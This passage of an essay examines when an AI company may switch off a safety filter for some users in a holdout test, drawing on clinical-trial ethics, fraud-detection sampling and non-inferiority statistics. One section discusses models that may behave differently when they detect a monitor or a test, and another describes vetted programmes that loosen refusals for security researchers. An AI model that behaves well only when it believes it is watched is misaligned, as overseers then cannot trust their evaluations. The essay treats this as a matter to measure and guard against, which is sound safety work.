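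Adding all the harms and benefits into a single total can also mislead. A drug's side effects usually fall on the patient it is meant to help, but a filter often protects one person and frustrates another. London's distinction suggests that a great deal of annoyance to many users shouldn't outweigh serious injury to a few. Wrongly blocking medical questions can threaten basic interests too, so a reviewer should look at what the filter blocks as well as how often. A reply that gives a user exactly what he wanted may also hurt a bystander, and uncertainty about which group of users will do better doesn't justify that risk.

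### Removing protection and delaying it

Clinical equipoise treats removing a safeguard and delaying a new one alike, though removal may seem worse. Freedman asks whether informed experts know that one arm is inferior, and London asks whether they know of a better available option. Neither answer depends on whether participants already had the safeguard. If everyone knows that a new filter prevents serious harm, a company that leaves some users without it fails to meet this standard, just as it would if it switched off an old filter known to do the same.

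Removing a safeguard can still be worse than delaying one, because people who have grown used to a filter may be in more danger without it than people who never had it. The company may also have told them that the filter was there, and a promise or an advertisement can create an obligation that merely having the feature doesn't. Users may also rely on a delayed safeguard if the company has already announced it publicly.

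A company usually knows more about an old filter than a new one, but real uncertainty about the old filter can return when the company replaces the model, because the existing evidence came from the previous model.

A company may be unable to give a new safeguard to everyone at once, for example because it lacks the computing power to check every reply. That limit justifies delaying the safeguard for some users, but it is rarely a reason to remove an existing one. Choosing who waits by lottery is fair and lets the company compare the two groups without adding risk. Once the company can protect everyone, keeping some users waiting to improve its data means withholding a safeguard on purpose, which requires the same evidence of uncertainty as removing one.

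### Three cases

Suppose three outside laboratories test a new model with and without its safety filter, each sending it 10,000 hostile requests. The model gives two dangerous replies without the filter and one with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Most experts conclude that the filter now only slows the service and blocks harmless questions. A few think the tests missed what happens in long conversations, or when users spend weeks looking for weaknesses.

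This is clinical equipoise, and a holdout could resolve it. Fried's rule would, oddly, require a sponsor that now leans towards removing the filter to remove it for everyone, exposing far more people on the same evidence. The sponsor should still fix in advance how much worse the holdout group may do (the non-inferiority margin), and it should apply London's test to particular kinds of user. If no informed expert would switch the filter off for someone who has told the model about suicidal thoughts, such users should keep it. If the laboratory tests had convinced everybody that the filter could be removed, a holdout would be unnecessary, and the company could withdraw the filter in stages while watching for problems.

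Suppose a filter is known to prevent harm, and a company turns it off for some users only to measure its effect on engagement. Every informed expert would expect those users to be worse off, so the test fails Freedman's first condition. It also fails under Miller and Brody unless the risk is trivial, because the knowledge gained is mainly of commercial value. It fails under the Declaration's rule if the harm is serious. People who think consent is enough might accept the test if users agreed to it, but the company would have to tell users that it expects them to be less safe and wants to see whether they use the product more.

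Judging by the reported reason for it, TikTok's holdout resembles this case, though nobody has publicly shown how well the safeguard worked. A sponsor can't justify such a test by also measuring harm, because measuring an outcome doesn't make anyone uncertain about it.

Suppose a company's safety staff and outside psychiatrists disagree about a filter that replaces any reply about self-harm with a helpline number. The staff have seen in their logs that the filter stops dangerous replies. The psychiatrists think it does more harm than good, because they have interviewed users who felt dismissed and stopped looking for help.

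The reviewer should first have each side read the other's evidence, which may resolve the disagreement. If they still disagree, this is the kind of dispute that clinical equipoise was designed for. But London's test also requires that no other option be better than both arms in everyone's opinion. Both sides might prefer a filter that blocks dangerous instructions, offers the helpline and lets the conversation continue. If so, the company should build that filter instead of testing two worse options.

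If there is no such option, disagreement among experts still isn't enough to justify the test. One side believes that people in the holdout group will die, and it may be right. In many medical trials, patients are already in danger from their disease whichever treatment they get, but most of these users were in no danger until the test began. Miller and Brody's limit on excessive risk is vague, but it is a sensible addition here because clinical equipoise doesn't limit how much harm one side may predict.

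### Evidence to demand from the sponsor

Nobody can judge whether a trial is ethical without first judging how strong the existing evidence is, as Worrall (2008), in *Evidence and Ethics in Medicine*, argues from the case of a treatment for newborns with a dangerous lung condition. A reviewer should therefore ask for the evidence before discussing the sponsor's reasons, and should expect at least the following:

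- **The decision the test will inform.** The sponsor should state which harms it will measure, who might suffer them, and which results would lead it to keep or drop the safeguard. If it would keep the safeguard whatever happened, or drop it whatever happened, the test has no purpose that could justify the risk.
- **Everything the company already knows.** This includes the documents in which staff argued for releasing the safeguard, earlier experiments, incident reports, user complaints and any logs that nobody has analysed. Where an analysis of existing data could settle the question, the company should do it first.
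- **What the company has told other people.** A company that advertises a filter as protecting children, or has described it that way to a regulator, needs to explain why it now claims not to know whether it works. New evidence or a new model might be a good explanation.
- **Named experts on both sides.** They should have seen the same evidence, and some should be independent of the sponsor. Each should write down their view and their reasons before the test starts, along with any financial interest in the result.
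- **Numerical forecasts.** Each expert should estimate the chance that the holdout group will come to more harm, and how much more. If the lowest estimate is 95%, polite language about "open questions" shouldn't persuade anyone that there is equipoise.
- **An answer about their own families.** Freedman imagines an ethics committee asking researchers whether they would want their relatives to have the treatment they prefer, and he argues that a yes isn't fatal. The question tells a reviewer more when it goes to all the experts. If every one of them would leave the filter on for their own teenager, the disagreement probably doesn't extend to teenagers.
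- **The result that would change each expert's mind.** If neither side can name one that the planned test could produce, the test will expose people to risk and leave the dispute where it was.

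## Finding a way to answer the question with less exposure

Even when experts disagree about a safeguard, a sponsor shouldn't switch it off for anyone if a safer design would answer the question. Several such designs exist, and a sponsor should try them roughly in order, starting with those that expose people least.

### Replaying stored conversations

A company can test a model without its safeguard on conversations that have already happened. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, describes how OpenAI does this to predict how a new model will behave. OpenAI takes a stored conversation, cuts it off at some point, and has the new model write the next reply. It then counts how often these replies, which no user sees, contain a given kind of misbehaviour.

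A sponsor could use the same method to count the dangerous replies a model writes and the share its filter would catch. Because the model is answering a real request, it is less likely to detect that it is being tested. OpenAI looked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in about 1.3 million conversations, all from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*, the researchers fixed their predictions for one model, GPT-5.4, before they could see real usage data, so they could not adjust them afterwards.

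Replay can test only one new reply at a time, because the user never responds to it. The stored conversations also come from a service that had its filter on, so they leave out whatever people had stopped asking for. Replay can also miss rare harms. A summary by gmagazine puts the limit at behaviour that occurs once in 200,000 messages. On a service that handles a billion messages a month, behaviour just too rare to measure could still occur almost 5,000 times a month.

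### Logging what the safeguard blocks

The company can keep the filter on, store the replies it blocks, and have reviewers read a sample. If 95% of the sample is harmless, the company has good reason to change the filter without running a holdout.

When a bank blocks a payment as fraudulent, it never learns whether it was right. *Prisoners of Their Own Devices* (2022), a paper on fraud detection, calls this problem selective labels. A chat service has less difficulty, because its reviewers can read a blocked reply and judge whether it was dangerous, though they can't tell what the user would have done with it.

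A company that reads only blocked replies also learns nothing about what the filter misses. Insurers make a similar mistake when they investigate only suspicious claims, which can leave them with a wrong idea of what fraud looks like. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends choosing claims partly at random. The company can likewise review a random sample of replies that passed the filter. Users have already received those replies, so the review adds no exposure.

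A reviewer should check what a sponsor means by "logging", because a filter that no longer protects users may produce much the same records as one that still blocks harmful content. Microsoft's *How to configure content filters with Azure OpenAI Service* describes an "annotate only" setting for approved customers, in which the filter labels harmful content without blocking it.

### Simulated users

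A second model can play the user and keep the conversation going for many turns, which replay cannot do. Nobody is at risk, and the sponsor can run as many conversations as it can pay for.

However, simulated users differ from real ones in ways that matter for safety. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on 165 tasks. The simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback than the people did, and more capable models did not necessarily simulate people more faithfully. For *Lost in Simulation* (2026), Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues recruited participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for a set of online shopping tasks. The tested system's measured success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model simulated the customer. Simulated users understated the system's performance on hard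 tasks, overstated it on moderately difficult ones, and exposed different failures than real users did. They worked least well as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

Both studies covered routine tasks like retail service. A model probably does no better at imitating someone who is suicidal or who has spent three weeks trying to get around a filter, though neither study tested that. While the filter is still on, a sponsor can check its simulator by comparing simulated conversations with real ones. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) does this by sorting both sets into clusters of similar behaviour and comparing how common each cluster is. Simulated users are good for finding failures, but a sponsor shouldn't decide whether to remove a safeguard based on a rate of harm measured on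 them.

### Staff and paid volunteers

People who know the filter is off can use the model under supervision and say afterwards what a reply meant to them. Volunteers are better than staff, since staff know the product too well and may find it hard to refuse their employer.

Volunteer groups are usually too small to measure rare harm. At the rates in the invented example of the 1% holdout, 500 volunteers would receive only one or two dangerous replies in a month without the filter and perhaps one with it, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Giving volunteers hostile tasks can produce more cases, but the test then measures how the model handles those tasks rather than how often ordinary users receive dangerous replies. A responsible sponsor also wouldn't recruit people in crisis, for whom the filter may matter most.

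### Customers who ask for fewer restrictions

Some users want a safeguard removed because it gets in the way of legitimate work. Security researchers, for instance, have to write attack code to test whether a system is vulnerable. AI companies now run programmes that loosen safeguards for such users after checking who they are.

Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) covers its Claude models and has three tiers. Individuals and organisations can apply for the lowest, which allows work such as malware analysis. The middle tier is for organisations that test systems by attacking them, and each can have up to 75 approved users. The highest tier allows up to 25 and covers tests of critical systems such as power grids. Anthropic reviews each applicant for this tier with the US government. Every tier prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data. Anthropic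 normally requires participants to let it retain their data, which it uses to monitor for misuse. It can narrow or withdraw access at any time.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two tiers, Blue and Red. On some models, approved customers can turn on a setting, off by default, that reduces refusals while OpenAI's other safeguards stay in place. Individuals can apply only for Blue, and must be at least 18, verify their identity and sign in with a physical security key. OpenAI's 2026 business terms let it suspend access at its sole discretion and require customers that break the rules to cover third parties' claims against OpenAI. OpenAI acknowledges in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect vetting to prevent all misuse.

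These programmes can show how often a safeguard blocks legitimate work and how the model behaves when experts push it hard. Their results are weak evidence about the general public, because the companies choose participants for their skill and low risk, and the participants know they are being monitored. A lack of incidents among vetted professionals would therefore be a poor reason to remove the filter for everyone.

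When a sponsor can't admit all approved applicants at once, it could get better evidence by choosing among them at random. The people admitted and the people still waiting would then all have wanted fewer restrictions. The result would still apply only to people like them, and bystanders, such as the owner of a computer system that a dishonest customer attacks, would not have consented.

It also matters whether the customer has users of its own. OpenAI forbids customers to use Daybreak in products for their own users, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products whose users can prompt the model directly. Microsoft lets customers apply to modify filters only if they have a Microsoft account team or are in an eligible programme. If one of these Microsoft customers serves the public, its users may lose a protection they never asked to give up.

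### Comparing users who chose different settings

A company can let all users switch a safeguard off, then compare those who do with those who don't. This is ethically attractive because nobody loses protection without choosing to, but it can give badly wrong answers. *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2022) found this by comparing such estimates with the results of randomised experiments on Twitter.

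They used four experiments, each involving millions of users, in which Twitter had randomly put some users in a control group that never had one feature. The others had the feature by default but could turn it off, and between 1% and 10% did. Three of the features were personalised: phone notifications, email notifications and the ranking of posts in the timeline. The fourth, a quality filter, hid notifications that a model classified as low quality.

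The randomised estimate is the average difference between the two assigned groups, divided by the share of people offered the feature who kept it. If people offered the feature spend 9 minutes more on Twitter on average than the control group, and 90% of them keep it, the effect on those who keep it is 10 minutes. For the second estimate, Milli and colleagues ignored the control group and compared people who kept the feature with people who turned it off, as a company without an experiment would have to do.

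They made this comparison in four ways. One was a simple difference in averages. Another matched users who were alike on three characteristics, such as whether their posts were public. The other two used statistical models to adjust for 12 characteristics, including the account's age, its number of followers and its privacy settings.

All four methods failed in all four cases. For the three personalised features, they suggested that personalisation made people spend less time on Twitter, when the experiments showed that it made them spend more. They correctly showed that the quality filter reduced how often people blocked strangers who mentioned them, but overstated this reduction by 2.5 to 5 times.

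Of the four cases, the quality filter is the closest to a safeguard. Milli and colleagues suggest that people who turned it off may have received more bad notifications to begin with. A similar bias would make an AI filter look more useful than it is. That error would at least favour keeping the filter, but the other three cases give no reason to expect an error on the safe side.

Better adjustment might not help. After weighting, the groups looked reasonably similar on nearly all 12 characteristics, so a standard check would have passed an estimate that was wrong. *From Web(logs) to Web(AI)* (2026), a review of social media research, notes that matching adjusts only for differences researchers have measured. Milli and colleagues describe a "Catch-22" in which companies give users choices partly because nobody can model what each person wants, but the comparison works only if researchers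 can account for everything that affects both the choice and the outcome.

Four cases on one platform can't prove that the method always fails. It also remains useful for the narrower purpose of learning how users who opt out fare, which a company needs to know if it plans to leave the choice to users.

If a filter blocks every reply above a certain risk score, the company can also compare conversations in which a reply scored just below the cut-off with those in which one scored just above it. These should be nearly alike apart from the blocking, so any difference in what happens next shows the filter's effect without exposing anyone new. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, measures the effect only for borderline replies. Milli and colleagues list it among the exceptions to their argument.

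### Releasing a small share of blocked cases

Companies that fight payment fraud have a way to learn about cases further from the cut-off. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk by Manapat, explains how the payments company Stripe used it. Stripe's model gave each payment a risk score, and in Manapat's example the company blocked every payment that scored above 50. After a year, a retrained model performed much worse because the blocked payments were missing from its training data.

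The simplest remedy is to let through a random 5% of the payments the system would have blocked. Each released payment then represents 20 that the system would have blocked. Manapat improves on this by lowering the chance of release as the fraud score rises, so the company learns most about the payments it is least sure of and lets through little obvious fraud. To correct for the unequal chances, analysts weight each released payment by one divided by its chance of release.

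The same calculation works for an output filter. In this invented example, the filter blocks 15,000 replies in a month, each in a different conversation. A "bad outcome" means a serious problem later in the same conversation.

| Risk score | Blocked | Chance of release | Released | Bad outcomes | Weight | Estimated bad outcomes if all were released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51–70 | 10,000 | 5% | 500 | 20 | 20 | 400 |
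| 71–90 | 4,000 | 1% | 40 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 91–100 | 1,000 | 0.1% | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The filter prevents an estimated 2,400 bad outcomes a month, if blocking a reply always prevents the problem. The company can also work out that raising the cut-off from 50 to 70 would let another 10,000 replies reach users, of which about 400 would end badly, give or take 175 for chance. Manapat notes that the same released cases can be used to judge any number of other cut-offs or filters with no further exposure.

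If these estimates are right, releasing 5% of everything would have caused about 120 bad outcomes, compared with 31 here. But the lower exposure makes the result for the riskiest replies almost useless, because it rests on one conversation. If that conversation had gone well, the estimated total would have been 1,400 instead of 2,400. In more than a third of months, the lottery would release nothing from that band. Stripe's estimates had the same problem, jumping when single payments with very large weights entered or left the 90-day window.

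Replies that could get someone killed should have zero chance of release. No weighting of the released replies can make up for the missing ones, so the sponsor has to accept that it will learn nothing about them this way. *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021) describes a policy of favouring releases where the expected cost is lower or the model is less certain. A payments company can set a monthly budget for fraud and pay for its mistakes, but a chat service usually can't undo an injury, so its chances of release should fall much faster as the expected harm rises.

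Released cases also have to be independent of one another. Someone whose payment fails may try again ten times, so Manapat recommends releasing or blocking the whole payment session. For a chat service, that would mean releasing a whole conversation, which could expose the user to more than one bad reply. Selective release also can't show how people would behave once they learned that the filter was gone, because the rest of the service still has it and users still expect it.

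### Removing only what the model can detect

To test whether the model's good behaviour depends on the safeguard, a sponsor can remove only the signs of the safeguard that the model can detect, such as a mention of a monitor in its instructions, and keep a separate check between the model and the user. The sponsor then compares the model's replies with and without those signs, as they were before the check removed anything dangerous. Users in both groups get only checked replies.

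The sponsor should try this on stored conversations first, which exposes no users. With real users the exposure is small but not zero, because the check will miss some bad replies and the model may write more of them.

A blocked reply may reveal the check to the model on its next turn. The sponsor can exclude the rest of the conversation, but then it learns little about conversations that keep getting worse. A result of no difference is also ambiguous, because the model may behave well regardless or may have assumed from its training that any public service has a filter. This design is still much easier to defend than an ordinary holdout, since it varies what the model can detect and leaves the user's protection mostly unchanged.

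### Limits on a holdout that is still needed

Some questions will remain, especially about how real people behave over months without the safeguard. A sponsor that still needs a holdout can exclude the people most likely to be hurt. It should exclude them before random assignment, so that the exclusions apply equally to the holdout group and the protected group.

The test should leave out minors. The result then can't justify removing the safeguard for minors, however reassuring it looks, so the company should keep the safeguard on for them. The sponsor should include only accounts it has good reason to think belong to adults. This may over-represent paying customers or people willing to show identification, who may use the service differently.

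People at known risk, such as those who have told the model about suicidal thoughts, should keep the safeguard too. Leaving them out of the test can greatly reduce the measured benefit. Suppose a filter prevents 200 cases of harm per 100,000 users, and 120 of them occur among the 2,000 users at known risk. A test on the other 98,000 would find about 82 per 100,000, less than half the rate for all users. That result might support removing the filter for those 98,000, but it would badly understate how much harm the filter prevents across the whole service. Excluding people at known risk also doesn't protect anyone whose risk the company doesn't know about.

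The sponsor should keep every other protection on during the test, which then measures only what this safeguard adds to the rest. If two filters catch the same 90 dangerous replies, removing either one lets none of them through, so testing each filter separately would make both look useless. Removing both would let all 90 through. A company that drops one filter after such a test therefore needs new evidence before it drops the other.

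A rescue rule restores the safeguard for anyone who shows signs of harm. The sponsor has to define those signs in advance and look for them equally hard in both groups. Someone who gets the safeguard back still counts as a member of the holdout group, and the harm that triggered the rescue counts as an outcome. Otherwise the group would look healthier each time its worst-affected members left.

Rescuing users in the holdout group who get worse makes the safeguard look less useful than it is, because those users are then protected for part of the test. It also prevents the sponsor from learning how bad the harm would have become. These drawbacks are worth accepting, since the alternative is to watch someone get worse for the sake of better data.

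The signs used to decide when to restore a user's filter can be fairly crude. OpenAI used models to find stored conversations in which the user's mood had worsened, and found that these were about twice as likely as others to contain a breach of its published rules for model behaviour. If 1% of the other conversations contained a breach, about 98 out of 100 flagged ones would be false alarms. A flag this unreliable would be a weak basis for accusing a model of misconduct, but here a false alarm only restores the filter that most users already have.

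A rescue rule can't help when the first sign of harm is a death or a serious injury. It also does little to protect bystanders, because a user who gets help hurting someone else may show no distress. For those harms, the sponsor should leave the relevant part of the safeguard on for everyone and give up measuring its effect in the holdout.

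## Setting the size, the duration and the harm that will be tolerated

A sponsor that still needs a holdout after excluding the people at most risk has to decide how many users to include and for how long. A small group limits how many people the test can hurt. But serious harms are usually rare, so a small group may have none during the test even if the safeguard prevents many across the service. The people in the group would then have taken a risk without helping to show whether the safeguard works. According to *A tutorial on pilot studies*, Halpern and colleagues consider it unethical to run a trial too small to answer its question, with exceptions for rare diseases and early-phase studies.

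### The arithmetic of a rare harm

Suppose a hypothetical chat service with its filter on causes 1 serious event, such as an injury that needs hospital treatment, per 100,000 user-weeks (one user-week is one person using the service for one week). Experts disagree about whether the filter still prevents any of these events, but they agree that the rate without it would be at most 3 per 100,000 user-weeks.

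A holdout of 100,000 users for four weeks covers 400,000 user-weeks. The sponsor should expect 4 events if the filter is redundant and up to 12 if it is not, so the test may harm up to 8 extra people.

The actual count will vary by chance. If events are rare and independent, the count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly *k* events is e^(−λ) × λ^*k* / *k*!, where λ is the expected number. Suppose the sponsor decides in advance to raise an alarm at 9 events. With 4 expected, the chance of 9 or more is about 2%, which is the false alarm rate. With 12 expected, the chance of 8 or fewer is about 15%, so the harm would trigger the alarm about 85% of the time.

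| Holdout | Expected events, filter redundant | Expected events, worst case | Extra people harmed, worst case | Alarm at | False alarm | Harm detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 users, 2 weeks | 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 2% | 55% |
| 100,000 users, 4 weeks | 4 | 12 | 8 | 9 | 2% | 85% |
| 200,000 users, 4 weeks | 8 | 24 | 16 | 15 | 2% | 98% |
| 1,000,000 users, 4 weeks | 40 | 120 | 80 | 54 | 2% | over 99.9% |

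Ending the test after two weeks halves the harm, but the alarm would then detect the problem only slightly more than half the time. Doubling the group to 200,000 makes detection almost certain but could harm up to 8 more people. Going from there to a million users could harm another 64 and would barely improve detection, unless the sponsor wants to detect a smaller effect. A million-user test would detect a rise from 1 to 1.5 about 80% of the time, but a sponsor that proposes one should have to explain why it needs to detect a rise that small.

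The harm depends on the number of user-weeks, not the percentage of users. At these rates, TikTok's 10% group of about 15 million people would have had up to 300 extra events a week. Its reviewers advised testing on 1% of users for seven days, which would still have led to up to 30.

A sponsor can also shorten a test by enrolling more users. Testing 400,000 people for one week gives the same expected counts as testing 100,000 for four, and it cuts each person's added risk from 8 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. The shorter test spreads the risk more fairly, but it can't reveal harm that takes several weeks to build up. In either design, checking the count weekly against a stopping boundary can end a harmful test sooner.

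### When nothing has happened

A sponsor may report that the holdout group had no serious events. Surgeons used to make similar claims about new keyhole operations, and Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, reminded them of the rule of three, a formula by the statistician James Hanley. If none of *n* patients has a complication, and *n* is above 30, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the risk is about 3/*n*. This is because, if each patient has a risk *p*, the chance that none has a complication is (1 − *p*)^*n*, or roughly e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3.

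Suppose the sponsor runs a pilot with 10,000 users for four weeks and records no events. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 3 in 40,000 user-weeks, or 7.5 per 100,000, which is more than twice the worst rate that anyone predicted. Even if the filter normally prevents two out of three events, a pilot without it would have a 30% chance of recording none. The absence of incidents in a test of this size is therefore almost useless as evidence.

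In the full test, zero events would give an upper limit of 0.75 per 100,000, which is below the rate with the filter on. If removing the filter made no difference, the count would be zero less than 2% of the time, so a reviewer should suspect that the company isn't recording the events, not conclude that removing the filter made people safer. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using everything already known about a rate instead of relying on the zero alone, and warns that deliberately pessimistic limits can backfire in later decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that combining such limits makes the result even more pessimistic. For example, if a test records none of ten kinds of injury, adding up ten separate limits gives 30/*n*, while counting all the injuries together gives 3/*n*.

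### When the baseline is uncertain

Setting the alarm at 9 events depends on the company knowing how often serious events happen with the filter on. If the true baseline is 1.5 instead of 1, the expected number of events in the holdout is 6 even if the filter is redundant, and the false alarm rate rises from 2% to 15%. If the true baseline is 0.5 and removing the filter triples it, the expected number is also 6, and the alarm fails to detect the harm 85% of the time. The company can't distinguish these two situations from the holdout count.

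The company should therefore count events in the protected group during the same weeks. On a service with 10 million users, the 9.9 million who keep the safeguard would have about 400 events in four weeks, enough to estimate the baseline to within about 10%. Using last year's rate instead would have the same problems as a before-and-after comparison.

Sometimes a company can find serious events only by following up with people individually, which it can't do for millions. If it follows 100,000 protected users and the 100,000 in the holdout group, it should expect 16 events in the worst case, 12 of them in the holdout. To keep false alarms near 1%, it would have to raise the alarm only if at least 13 of the 16 were in the holdout, which would happen only about 40% of the time. An alarm that catches harm 85% of the time when the baseline is known can therefore miss it more than half the time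 when the company has to estimate the baseline from a group of the same size.

### The non-inferiority margin

The filter may still be necessary even if no alarm is triggered. For example, 7 events in the holdout group would be below the alarm level, but the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would extend to 3.6 per 100,000 user-weeks, which is above the experts' worst case.

A non-inferiority trial puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to remove the protection. The sponsor sets a non-inferiority margin in advance, which is the largest acceptable worsening. It then has to show that the whole 95% confidence interval lies on the acceptable side of that margin. If the margin is 2 extra events per 100,000 user-weeks, the four-week test passes only if there are 5 events or fewer. The test would pass about 79% of the time if the filter is redundant, and would wrongly pass about 2% of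 the time if the filter prevents two events out of three. If there are 6 to 8 events, the test doesn't pass but the alarm isn't raised either, and the company should keep the filter.

A margin of 2 is still too large, because it could allow the filter's entire effect to be lost. The FDA's *Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials to Establish Effectiveness* (2016), guidance from the US drug regulator, distinguishes M1, the entire effect of the established treatment, from M2, the largest clinically acceptable loss of that effect. M2 can never exceed M1 and is usually smaller. The FDA's example is reteplase, a drug that dissolves blood clots after a heart attack. Earlier trials showed that an older drug, streptokinase, lowered the death rate by 2.6 percentage points, and by at least 2.1 allowing for chance. The FDA decided that a new drug should lose no more than half of the 2.1 points, so the trial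 had to rule out a death rate 1.05 points higher than with streptokinase. It did, and the FDA approved reteplase.

A stricter margin better protects future users, but it requires a larger test, which may harm more people. If the sponsor halved the margin in the filter example to 1 extra event, it would need about 1.3 million user-weeks, or 325,000 users for four weeks, to give a redundant filter an 84% chance of passing. In the worst case, that test would harm 26 extra people instead of 8.

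Careless measurement also makes removing the safeguard look safer. Missed events usually cause a trial that looks for a difference to fail, but they can make a non-inferiority trial succeed. If staff record only half the serious events in the holdout group, they should expect to count 6 instead of 12, and the chance that the alarm at 9 detects the harm falls from 85% to 15%. The FDA warns that "sloppiness" creates a bias towards finding non-inferiority. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) warns that a trial unable to detect real differences may be uninterpretable. A sponsor should show in advance that it can find serious events, for instance by checking whether its system picks up cases it already knows about from complaints or hospital reports.

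### Two trials of stopping beta-blockers

Cardiologists have faced nearly the same question as a company deciding whether it still needs an old filter. Doctors have long prescribed beta-blockers, which slow the heart, after heart attacks. But the drugs can cause tiredness and dizziness, and other treatments have improved since the early trials. The French ABYSS trial, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* as *Beta-Blocker Interruption or Continuation after Myocardial Infarction* (2024), tested whether patients could safely stop taking them.

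ABYSS enrolled 3,698 patients at 49 sites. Their hearts pumped reasonably well (at least 40% of the blood in the main chamber with each beat), and none had had a cardiovascular event in the previous six months. Half, chosen at random, stopped the drug, typically about three years after their heart attack, and everyone knew who had stopped. The researchers set the margin at 3 percentage points and counted deaths, non-fatal heart attacks, non-fatal strokes and hospital admissions for cardiovascular reasons over a median of three years.

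One of these events happened to 432 of the 1,812 patients who stopped (23.8%) and 384 of the 1,821 who continued (21.1%). The difference of 2.8 points was within the margin, but the 95% confidence interval ran from just above 0 to 5.5 points. ABYSS therefore did not show non-inferiority, because it could not rule out a worsening almost twice as large as the researchers had agreed to accept.

*Beta-Blocker Therapy After Myocardial Infarction* points out that this doesn't show that stopping leads to worse outcomes, which ABYSS wasn't designed to test. Still, the interval lies just above zero, which suggests that stopping may be harmful. About 50 more patients had an event in the group that stopped. According to *Impact of left ventricular ejection fraction on the effect of beta-blocker therapy*, the difference came from coronary hospital admissions, while deaths, heart attacks and strokes were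 similar in the two groups. Stopping the drug also didn't improve quality of life, which was one of the main reasons to try stopping. The European Society of Cardiology (2024) took the result as support for long-term treatment.

A later South Korean trial, SMART-DECISION, reached the opposite conclusion. *Discontinuation of Beta-Blocker Therapy after Myocardial Infarction* (2026) reports that 2,540 stable patients who had taken beta-blockers for at least a year were randomly assigned to stop or continue. In the group that stopped, 58 patients died, had another heart attack or were admitted for heart failure, compared with 74 in the group that continued. The estimated four-year rates were 7.2% and 9.0%. The hazard ratio, which compares how fast events occur in the two groups, was 0.80, with a confidence interval from 0.57 to 1.13. The upper limit was below the margin of 1.4, so the trial showed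 non-inferiority.

The two trials' results differ less than their conclusions. SMART-DECISION left coronary admissions out of its main result, although these accounted for the difference between the groups in ABYSS. Its margin was also a ratio, 1.4, whereas ABYSS used a difference in percentage points. ABYSS would have met a margin of 1.4, since its hazard ratio was 1.16 with an upper limit of 1.33. But that margin would have been far too loose for ABYSS, allowing the event rate to rise from 21% to about 28%. In SMART-DECISION, where events were rarer, it allowed a rise of only about 3.4 percentage points.

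ABYSS also recorded 816 events, compared with 132 in SMART-DECISION, so ABYSS remains the better evidence on hospital admissions. Joo-Yong Hahn, the senior author of SMART-DECISION, applies its result only to appropriately selected patients. He says in the American College of Cardiology's summary of the trial, *SMART-DECISION* (2026), that these patients can consider stopping treatment after discussing it with their doctor, if their blood pressure and heart rate are monitored. A company that passed a similar test would have grounds to remove its filter for the kinds of users it had tested, while continuing to watch for harm.

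A sponsor should therefore decide before the test which harms to count and whether to express the margin as a ratio or an absolute difference. For rare events, this choice greatly affects how a result sounds. A rise from 1 to 3 injuries per 100,000 user-weeks can be described as "three times as many injuries" or "2 more per 100,000 user-weeks". On a service with 10 million users, both mean 200 more injured people a week. The sponsor should give all three figures to whoever has to approve the margin.

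### Who should set the margin

In medicine, Morlock, Rose and Powers (2023) complain in *Perspectives of US Adults on Antimicrobial Trials With Noninferiority Designs* that investigators, drug companies and regulators routinely choose the non-inferiority margin, although international guidance calls for margins that are acceptable to patients. *Non-inferiority trials*, a review of 168 articles in major medical journals, found a justification for the margin in only 45%. Practice has improved somewhat. Another review, *Non-Inferiority Trials*, found that the share of trials that cited patients' values rose from 0.3% in 2014 to 20.7% in 2019.

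Willems, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *How can non-inferiority studies with mortality end points be ethically justified?*, argue that "acceptable-inferiority trials" would be a more honest name for non-inferiority trials. They say the loss must be acceptable to the patients and to an ethics committee that judges each case. They think some increase in the risk of death can be acceptable, because patients often accept such risks in ordinary care to avoid burdensome treatment. They also warn that the margin of tolerated loss can be too narrow, which makes it almost impossible to abandon a treatment that does little good.

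They advise PROFID-EHRA, a trial comparing heart patients with and without an implanted defibrillator, whose margin is easy to misread. In earlier trials the device multiplied risk by 0.75, so going without it multiplies risk by 1.333, the inverse. The trial's margin is a relative risk of 1.336, which would allow the loss of the device's entire historical effect. By the FDA's reasoning that is too much. Willems and colleagues describe the accepted worsening as a rise in yearly deaths from 4.75% to about 5.26%, but that is roughly the largest difference the trial could observe and still pass. The true rate could be as high as about 6.3%. The trial may still be justified, because drug treatment has improved and the device probably prevents fewer deaths than it used to. But patients asked to approve the margin need to be told that yearly deaths could reach about 6.3%.

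For a safeguard, the sponsor can propose a margin, but people without a stake in the result should approve it. The approvers should include users like those in the holdout group, a specialist in the harm concerned, and someone to represent bystanders. A sponsor may ask for a wider margin because removing the filter would make the service faster or block fewer harmless requests. The FDA allows a wider margin for a treatment shown to have an important advantage, while the European Medicines Agency's draft would not let sponsors widen it for advantages they only assume. The European rule is safer here because an assumed advantage may not appear, as happened with quality of life in ABYSS.

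The draft also says that if no feasible trial could rule out an important worsening, the sponsor should admit this instead of choosing whatever margin it can achieve. A company under pressure to launch will be tempted to choose the achievable margin anyway.

### A ceiling on expected harm

The margin limits how much worse off future users may be if the company removes the safeguard, and a separate ceiling should limit the harm done by the test itself. The sponsor should calculate that harm from the worst plausible rate rather than the rate it hopes for, and set the ceiling before calculating the sample size. If it chooses the sample size first, it will come to accept whatever harm that size implies.

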